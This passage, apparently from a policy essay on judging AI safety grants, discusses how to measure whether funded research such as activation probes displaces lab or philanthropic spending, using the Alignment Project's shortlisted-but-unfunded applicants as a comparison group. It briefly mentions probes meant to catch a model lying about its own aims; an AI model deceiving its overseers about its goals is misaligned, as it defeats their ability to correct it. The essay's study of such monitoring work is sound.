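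The answer can change quickly, as it did for probes. Open Philanthropy's 2025 guide said that, as far as the funder knew, activation monitoring had not yet proved useful for realistic oversight. By early 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both published work on misuse probes for their own models. A 2025 grant for probes that detect customers asking for help with cyberattacks would therefore have failed the one-year check. A grant to test whether such probes can catch a model lying about its own aims might have passed, because the labs' published results on misuse did not answer that question.

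Some of these signs are ambiguous. If a lab adopts the grantee's tool, the grant may have filled a gap, or it may have saved the lab from building the tool itself. If no company builds an equivalent, that may be because a free one already exists. The lab's plans from before the grant are better evidence than what its staff remember two years later.

The best comparison may be with applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which left 41 shortlisted proposals without a grant from that round. UK AISI could ask those teams in 2027 and 2028 whether they did the work anyway, who paid for it and whether the results are public. If companies had paid for 30 of the 41 and the teams had published in time to be useful, displacement for similar projects would be around 73 percent. The figure for the winners could be higher,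 since stronger proposals should find other money more easily. If philanthropists had paid for most of the 30 instead, company displacement would be low, but the programme would still have added less research than it paid for.
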